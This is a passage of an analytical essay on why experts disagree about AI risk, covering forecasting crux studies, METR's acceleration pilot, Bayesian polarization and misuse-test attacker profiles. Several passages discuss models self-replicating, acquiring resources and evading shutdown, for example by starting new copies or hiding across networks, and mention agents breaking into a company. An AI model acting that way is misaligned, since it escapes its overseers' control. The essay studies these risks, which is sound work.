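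The study is moderate evidence against the common explanation that such disagreements arise because the two sides don't understand each other. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and people can repeat an argument without appreciating how strong it is. But 80 hours is far more time than most people ever spend on the opposing case.

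### How to score a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each question, a participant estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it was. The researchers then calculated the risk that the participant's forecasts implied if the answer was no.

They scored each question in two ways. Its value of information is how much the answer should shift one person's forecast on average, so a question about a shocking event scores low if that person considers the event almost impossible. Its value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts on average.

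The question that did best on the second score was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The table shows the forecasts of two participants whose pairing had the median score, under the study's aliases.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
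|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two chances in the bottom row by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22%. The average gap after the answer is therefore

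0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

This is about one point less than the current gap. The study scores questions on a logarithmic scale, on which this question removes 5.35% of the disagreement. No other question did better for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant.

The gap narrows only if METR does not find the abilities, because Yael then becomes less worried. If METR does find them, Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's view hardly changes, so they end up further apart.

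Yael, moreover, has no reason to expect any narrowing at all. With Yael's 31.5% in place of the combined 22%, the average gap comes to 22.7 points, exactly what it is now. With Blake's 15% it comes to 20.9. This is true of cruxes in general. If two people agree that a question has a probability *p* of being answered yes, and each person's forecasts are consistent, then

gap now = *p* × (gap if yes) + (1 − *p*) × (gap if no)

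A near-term test can be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two sides make different predictions about the result. If their predictions are the same, one answer may bring them together, but the other must then push them apart by enough to balance it. If an answer would make the sceptic the more worried of the two, the average size of the gap grows.

### Which questions mattered

These are the medians for some of the highest-scoring questions. The forecasts in a row may not average out exactly, because each median may come from a different person.

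| By 2030 | Chance of yes (worried / sceptics) | Worried group's risk forecast (if yes / if no) | Sceptics' risk forecast (if yes / if no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The computing needed to match the best score on a major benchmark falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
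| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |

Sceptics would become ten times as worried if METR found the abilities, but they considered that very unlikely. Some worried participants would shorten their timelines after such a finding, while others would be slightly reassured that evaluators had caught the problem early, so the group's median forecast would barely change whatever METR found.

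The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would not change their own estimate at all if the safety researchers halved theirs. Learning whether the researchers had done so should widen the gap in a typical pair of worried and sceptical participants from 30 points to about 33, because the researchers probably won't halve their estimates and the worried person would then become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared.

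Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their forecast if US economic growth averaged 4% a year, or if the government required companies to test models before release.

These scores are fragile. When participants spent about ten minutes on whether AI would cause two escalating disasters by 2030, the median worried participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if the disasters happened. When they spent about an hour on it, the figure was 17%, and the disasters now lowered their forecast instead of raising it. People also mispredicted their own reactions. Worried participants seldom expected particular policies to change their minds much, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers had begun paying more attention. The subtitle of the study's peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating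 in AI-risk debates* (2025), refers to exploring the "limits" of the method.

### METR's pilot on faster AI research

METR and the institute then tried the same approach on a nearer-term question, whether AI that automates AI research would greatly speed up progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) reports forecasts from 10 superforecasters and 8 experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. As in the biology surveys, participants gave forecasts conditional on stated test results.

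The main question was whether, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in some two-year period as it had made in the six years from 2018 through 2023. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which accounts for both the amount of computing and the efficiency of the methods. If a developer doubles its computing and improves its methods so that they need half as much for the same performance, effective compute grows fourfold.

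| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concluded that observing whether AI can do the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The median forecasts support this only if AI succeeds. A superforecaster who would go from 8% to 18% after a success would have to go below 8% after a failure, while an expert who would barely change their forecast after a success would usually barely change it after a failure either. So a failure would probably leave the two slightly further apart.

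Both groups thought they would learn little from human-level scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, because many already expected models to do that well by 2027. They disagreed more about a scenario in which a panel of experts concluded that AI could replace human researchers. Experts thought this would make a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

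The two groups disagreed most about what would follow an acceleration. METR asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median expert put each at more than 18% and the median superforecaster put each below 0.5%, at least a 36-fold difference, whereas their estimates for acceleration itself had differed by a factor of 2.5. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes.

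None of the informative conditions has clearly been met. In METR's November 2026 tests, the best public models could do checkable tasks that take people about a week, but did badly on open-ended work that needs judgement. This suggests that the models have probably matched people on day-long research tasks, but forecasters had agreed in advance that they would learn little from that result. Experts also do not agree that AI can replace human researchers.

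Whether progress has become three times as fast depends on the measure. The pilot compares progress with its pace from 2018 to 2024, before the general speed-up of April 2024. Counting both that speed-up and the one METR measured in 2026 gives a pace about 3.6 times as fast for Anthropic, or about 2.7 times using METR's estimate for all developers. Both figures come from a benchmark index, which does not convert directly into effective compute, and the faster pace has not yet lasted two years. The pilot's definition also relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge the models' relative economic value, so forecasters who accept it could still disagree about whether the condition has been met.

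### The joint statement on AI 2027 and normal technology

In November 2025, people on opposite sides of the debate about the pace of AI published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had worked on *AI 2027*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, wrote the first draft of the joint statement.

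The statement grew out of a workshop at CSET in July 2025, where several of them spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none. They agreed on eleven points, including these forecasts:

- Most existing benchmarks will soon saturate, possibly by 2027 or 2028.
- AI may still fail at ordinary tasks, such as reliably booking a flight, at the end of 2029.
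- "Strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper, will probably not arrive before 2029. If it did arrive in the next decade, AI would no longer be a normal technology.

They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, that AI should not control critical systems, that developers should accept independent audits, and that governments should watch for a secret "intelligence explosion".

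The two sides were much less specific about what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor said that their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. They had also written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The *AI 2027* group gave no equivalent conditions, but said that events since April 2025 and changes to their forecasting model had pushed their median dates for strong AGI back to 2030, 2033 and 2035. A reader asked in the comments what evidence in the next two or three years would move each side most, and what the *AI 2027* group would conclude if AI did most research tasks by 2027 but people still had to supply the new ideas.

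By late 2026 the evidence looked somewhat like that scenario, and it cast doubt on one of the shared forecasts. Both sides had expected that, before strong AGI arrived, partly automating AI research would speed it up, "but not dramatically so". METR estimates that research at Anthropic has doubled in speed, which Anthropic describes as dramatic in its own policy. The joint statement gave no number, so either side could say that the forecast still holds.

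### What near-term tests cannot reach

Under the scoring formula, the workshop's failure matters because if both sides make the same predictions for the next few years, neither can expect those years to bring them closer together. The statement reports ongoing work on measures that would distinguish the two futures early, but these will help only where the two views predict different results.

The 2023 participants also agreed about much of the distant future. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at almost all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. They also gave similar chances of extinction or another severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. A test that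 ends in 2030 can reveal little about the centuries between those dates.

Even effective cruxes would not close such a gap quickly. If ten independent questions each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, about 60% of the original disagreement would be left. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would respond to several answers at once, and real cruxes probably overlap.

Looking for a test that everyone accepts can also lead away from the subject of the dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from an adversarial collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, warns that requiring every theory to make a prediction can produce tests of side issues. In the AI debate, US growth figures are easy to check but nearly irrelevant. The METR question is relevant, but it is hard to check because evading deactivation could mean starting a new copy when someone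 shuts down the old one, or hiding across secured computer networks, which is far harder. One sceptic also pointed out that a model might have the abilities "only barely". OpenAI's agents broke into a real company in July 2026, which a worried participant might consider close to a yes. But a break-in does not show that a model can copy itself and avoid being switched off, so a sceptic could reasonably say the question is still open.

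The method has been better at locating disagreements than at resolving them. Forecasters in the METR pilot disagreed far more about the effects of rapid progress than about whether it would happen. The 2023 study found that sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations, whereas the worried group thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI. Some of these differences may matter less for policy than for forecasts. One sceptic in the study thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

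Kokotajlo said in November 2026 that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027, well ahead of the dates in the joint statement, while Kapoor said the models' weak results on open-ended work did not surprise him. If Kapoor and Narayanan still expect nothing dramatic in 2027, the two sides may finally have a crux they can test within about a year. They would first have to agree on how large a speed-up counts as dramatic, which earlier period to compare it with, and who decides.

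## Why the same result leads experts apart

Kokotajlo and Kapoor would have to agree on a baseline and a judge before a test could settle their disagreement. Readers of the earlier results disagreed because they made different assumptions of this kind, usually without stating them.

| Result | One reading | Another reading | Where they parted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 gave biologists small, non-significant gains (2024) | A mild uplift at most | Four times as many experts reached the danger mark | How much proof to demand |
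| o3 outscored 94% of virologists (2025) | Anyone can now get expert help | Written advice is not laboratory skill | The step that stops an attacker; what the test measures |
| o3 met a condition that forecasters had tied to a fivefold rise in epidemic risk (2025) | The risk has risen | The test was easier than it sounded | What the test measures |
| Novices with models did no better in a laboratory (2026) | Models help amateurs less than their scores suggest | The trial was too small and tested the wrong people | Who the attacker is |
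| Novices with models did far better on computer tasks (2026) | The expertise barrier is falling | The gains may not reach the laboratory | The step that stops an attacker |
| Mythos Preview found and exploited software flaws (2026) | A leap that justifies limited access | Cheap models can do much of it | The baseline; trust in the source |
| Time horizons doubled every few months (2019 to 2026) | Month-long tasks by 2027 | The tasks say little about real jobs | The shape of the trend; what the test measures |
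| Developers took 19% longer with AI (2025) | AI coding tools are oversold | Early tools, unpractised users | Whose work the trial represents |
| Anthropic's pace roughly doubled (2026) | Runaway progress may be close | One change of pace, measured from a slow start | The baseline; the shape of the trend; trust in the source |

Experts question what a test measures in biology, software and forecasting. Which step would stop an attacker matters mainly in biology, where much of the work is physical. Only misuse tests involve an attacker, although people asked a similar question about whom the 16 open-source maintainers in the developer trial could represent. The shape of the trend matters when people extrapolate, and trust in the source matters most when a company holds evidence that outsiders can't see.

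### Moving in opposite directions

The sceptic and the undecided reader in the first section ended up further apart, but both became more worried. Two people who agree on how strongly a result favours a claim will always move in the same direction. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) study people who move in opposite directions, each becoming more confident in their opposing beliefs after seeing the same data. Many researchers had taken this as a sign of irrationality. Jern and colleagues use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts influence one another, to show that consistent reasoners should sometimes behave this way.

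This can happen when a result depends on something besides the disputed claim. Take Anthropic's announcement that it would withhold Mythos Preview. Suppose two readers are unsure whether such a model is a real leap and whether the company is candid. They agree on the chance that the company would call the model too dangerous to sell in each case (I invented the figures):

| | The model is a leap | The model is ordinary |
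|---|---|---|
| Candid company | 80% | 10% |
| Publicity-seeking company | 30% | 60% |

The second row gives a cynic's view. A company seeking publicity would want to sell an extraordinary model, but it would lose little by withholding an ordinary one, especially if it was short of computing capacity.

The first reader is 90% sure the company is candid and gives a 60% chance that the model is a leap. For this reader, the announcement is five times as likely if the model is a leap (75% against 15%), so the estimated chance of a leap rises to 88%. The second reader gives a 10% chance that the company is candid and a 40% chance that the model is a leap. For this reader, the announcement is less likely if the model is a leap (35% against 55%), so the estimate falls to 30%. The gap between the readers grows from 20 points to 58, although they agree on every number in the table. A second announcement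 of the same kind would widen it to about 72 points.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the company's candour, such as the academic-led exploit benchmarks, would shift both readers' views in the same direction. Newport's position was milder than the cynic's because he would nearly ignore such announcements rather than count them against the company.

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, reports simulations in which this kind of divergence was relatively common among the networks they considered, though the simulations can't show how many human disagreements arise this way. *Rational Irrationality* applies such networks to opinions about climate change and finds that fitting them to experimental data can help identify why people's opinions diverge.

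The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks these models leave out something important. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, he points out that people's beliefs often move in predictable directions, which standard Bayesian reasoning does not allow. *Rational Polarization* explains that under the standard assumptions, your current opinion must match your best estimate of your future rational opinion. The second reader above obeys this rule. That reader saw a 47% chance of an announcement, which would lower the estimate to 30%, and a 53% chance of no announcement, which would raise it to 49%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to the original 40%. But a cynic who would also have treated an ordinary launch as proof of an ordinary model was going to become more cynical whatever happened, so by the same rule should already have been more cynical.

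Thezvi's complaint about people who shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic follows the same logic. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst rejects the standard assumptions rather than concluding that people who polarise predictably are irrational.

### Deciding what a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with other assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and much else. A failed prediction shows only that at least one of these is wrong.

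In the Active Site trial, for example, far fewer novices with access to models finished the core tasks than Hong and colleagues had predicted. Their prediction depended on the assumptions that mid-2025 models could give novices substantial practical help and that the trial could detect it. Detecting it required participants who could use the models well and tasks that beginners could finish in eight weeks.

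Suppose, for simplicity, that a null result was impossible if the models help and the trial was fair, and equally likely in every other case. One reader starts out 80% sure that the models help and 50% sure that the trial was fair. The other starts out 50% sure that the models help and 80% sure that the trial was fair.

| | Models help: before | Models help: after | Fair trial: before | Fair trial: after |
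|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes in the models | 80% | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| Believes in the trial | 50% | 17% | 80% | 67% |

Both readers followed Bayes' rule, but their disagreement about the models grew from 30 points to 50 because the first mostly blames the trial and the second mostly blames the models.

Duhem thought that scientists had to rely on good sense to decide where the blame belongs. They can do a little better by asking what else each explanation predicts. The trial's usage data and transcripts pointed more towards bad advice from the models than towards poor use of them. If bad advice was the cause, newer models that give better advice should produce a better result. The median forecaster expected only a small improvement in a 2026 repeat, and so doesn't seem to have found this explanation very convincing.

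### How much proof is enough

Marcus and OpenAI disagreed about how strong the evidence from the 2024 biology study had to be before anyone should worry. They agreed on most of the statistics, so differences in their background models or auxiliary assumptions explain little of the dispute.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it must be, he argued, depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. In 2000, Heather Douglas developed this idea, known as inductive risk, and argued that scientists also make such judgements earlier, when they choose their methods and classify ambiguous data.

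Decisions about safeguards show how this works. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *L* the net loss from leaving them off a dangerous model. The safeguards are worth having if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

A developer who thinks missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm should add safeguards once the probability of danger reaches 10%, while a sceptic who thinks the two errors are equally bad should wait until it reaches 50%. In the invented example from the section on the Virology Capabilities Test, a high score led to an estimate of 28%. The developer would therefore add safeguards and the sceptic wouldn't, even though they agree on how likely the model is to be dangerous.

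Most sceptics think a pandemic is worse than blocking some biology questions. They probably think *L* is small because safeguards prevent little harm when attackers can use other models or a library. So an apparent difference in values may be a factual disagreement about what safeguards achieve.

Douglas's point about methods applies to OpenAI's statistical correction for making 50 comparisons. The correction guarded against false alarms but allowed many misses, although OpenAI thought a miss might do more harm than a false alarm. Such a correction suits a journal trying to avoid false discoveries better than it suits a tripwire.

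The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Bengio and colleagues come close to this in the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, but they still had to choose which risks to cover. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems and leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition included.

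The burden of proof will matter more if tests can no longer show that a model isn't dangerous. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that existing methods might soon be unable to rule this out. Zhang adds that errors are more serious when people can download the model. The same 28% could therefore justify selling access to a filtered model but not publishing the model itself.

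### Motivated reasoning

A less charitable explanation is that experts believe what they want to believe. Dorst's *Why Rational People Polarize* lists this among the common explanations of political polarisation and cites a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The students found the study that supported their view more convincing and reported holding their original views more strongly at the end.

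Later work has weakened the second finding. In 1993, Arthur Miller and colleagues found that people said their attitudes had become more extreme, but before-and-after comparisons showed little of this. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, including one on the death penalty, and found no evidence that unwelcome information made people hold their views more strongly.

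The first finding, that people judge studies more favorably when they agree with the results, has held up better, but it doesn't prove that they are protecting their opinions. Someone with good reasons for a belief should be skeptical of a study that contradicts it, just as a physicist should be skeptical of a report of a perpetual-motion machine. To show that people are protecting their opinions, a researcher would have to find them applying a standard that their prior beliefs can't justify.

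The AI cases provide mixed evidence. Most forecasters who changed their estimates after learning the Active Site result moved in the direction it suggested. Marcus's record is also hard to explain by a fixed view of how capable AI is. He thought OpenAI's study showed GPT-4 helping people more than the company admitted, but he took METR's trial to suggest that coding tools help less than their reputation implies. Distrust of the industry's claims would explain both readings, and such distrust can be well founded.

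Financial motives, such as those of Anthropic and AISLE in the dispute over Mythos Preview, are easier to identify. They give readers a reason to check a company's claims, but they don't show that the company reasoned badly.

### Counting the kinds of disagreement

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure what divides people who argue about AI. They collected 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that has featured many AI researchers and executives, up to April 2025. Two language models independently broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third compared and merged their answers. The models supplied unstated premises when an argument needed them, and labelled each premise as one of five types:

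- a fact about the present or past
- a forecast
- a claim about causes
- a definition
- a moral judgement

Truong and colleagues then paired each of 26 optimistic arguments about extinction from AI with each of 43 pessimistic ones. Of the 1,118 pairs, 1,072 contained a real disagreement. For each pair, the models looked for the "root divergence", the earliest conflict that didn't depend on another one. The table compares how often each type was at the root with how often it would have been if the models had picked premises at random.

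| Type of premise | Share of root divergences | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 36.85% | 27.95% |
| Forecast | 26.68% | 15.11% |
| Factual | 18.84% | 38.13% |
| Definitional | 17.26% | 3.68% |
| Moral | 1.23% | 15.13% |

On jobs, 59% of the root divergences were about cause and effect, and none were about moral questions. The main dispute was whether past technologies, which destroyed some jobs and created others, are a good guide to AI. On extinction, Truong and colleagues found a recurring split between people who see AI as designed by engineers and people who see it as emerging from training in ways nobody can fully anticipate.

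The low share for morality fits the table of cases, where most of the assumptions concern how the world works. But the study's percentages are less precise than they look. The shares for extinction add up to 100.9%. Truong and colleagues also say they sorted 518 causal root divergences on this topic, which would be 48% of the 1,072 pairs, not 37%. The pairs aren't independent either, because they all come from only 69 arguments and each optimistic argument could appear in 43 pairs. The jobs result comes from just 13 arguments.

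The labels are also debatable. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun claims that people can control AI's behaviour through design, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims that controlling superintelligence is impossible. The models labelled this a *factual* disagreement, though it could equally be about a forecast or about causes. Two of the three researchers had previously found that language models tend to attribute too many conflicts to causal differences, the type that ranked first here.

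The study is weakest on moral disagreement. Speakers left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, so the models had to fill them in, often with something nobody disputes. For example, they added to Yampolskiy's argument the premise that the destruction of humanity is bad. Such premises will rarely conflict. The values that matter for inductive risk are about trade-offs, such as how much useful research to block for a small reduction in risk, and those tend to come up when people discuss what to do, not whether a danger exists. The podcast guests also weren't responding to a shared test result, so the percentages don't measure how often experts disagree about causes when they read the same evaluation.

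Truong and colleagues hope that a diagnosis like theirs will suggest a remedy, since research can address a causal dispute, while a moral one may need negotiation. But they acknowledge another group's finding that people became less open to opposing arguments when they learned that the other person thought differently.

### Saying who the attacker is

Several of the cases would have been easier to interpret if the testers had described the attacker they had in mind. Zhang proposes that evaluators do this before every misuse test, much as medical researchers register the analysis they plan before a trial. The description would place the attacker on six scales:

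- skill at using and modifying AI models
- prior knowledge of the subject
- the size and structure of the group
- equipment and facilities
- money
- time

Each scale has four or five levels with stated criteria, and evaluators can give a range if unsure. The money scale runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Zhang based its levels on what real attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, but Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars.

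Zhang works through two examples. The first is a lone graduate researcher in microbiology with access to a university laboratory, very little money and several months. Because this person already knows the biology, Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps an expert plan. The second is a group of five criminals who know little about their target but have some money, good tools and about a week. A test for them should measure whether the model quickly supplies the knowledge they lack. A safety policy might describe both as "moderately capable", although they call for different tests.

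Participants in OpenAI's 2024 study had up to five hours, which falls within Zhang's shortest level, under a day. Only about 5% of US terrorism cases with a known timeline involved so little planning. OpenAI did not claim that its sessions represented a whole attack, but stating the mismatch would have made its finding of "at most a mild uplift" look narrower from the start.

A profile for the Active Site trial would have shown an unusual combination of almost no training, no colleagues, eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory. Readers who worry about experts could have seen at once that the trial didn't address their concern. Other readers could have asked how many people fit that profile, a number also missing from the dispute over the Virology Capabilities Test.

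A profile would have helped less with Mythos Preview, because AISI had already said that its simulated attacker started with access to a weakly defended network, and much of the argument was about whether cheaper models could do the same work. But a test with a small budget can understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Zhang cites an AISI finding that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers let them process more text.

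The scales need testing before anyone relies on them. Zhang describes the criminal group as having "intermediate" fluency with AI but codes it one level higher, as "advanced". If the scheme's inventor can apply it inconsistently, two companies could easily do so too. Zhang also compares the current situation with ratings of companies' environmental and social records, in which six agencies' scores correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in which attributes the agencies chose to rate explained 38% of the divergence, so most of it would have remained even if they had shared a list of attributes.

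Time horizons, METR's developer trial and the pace of research at Anthropic involve no attacker, so Zhang's scheme does not apply to them. The closest equivalent for the trial would have been to state, before the results came in, which developers the 16 maintainers were supposed to represent.
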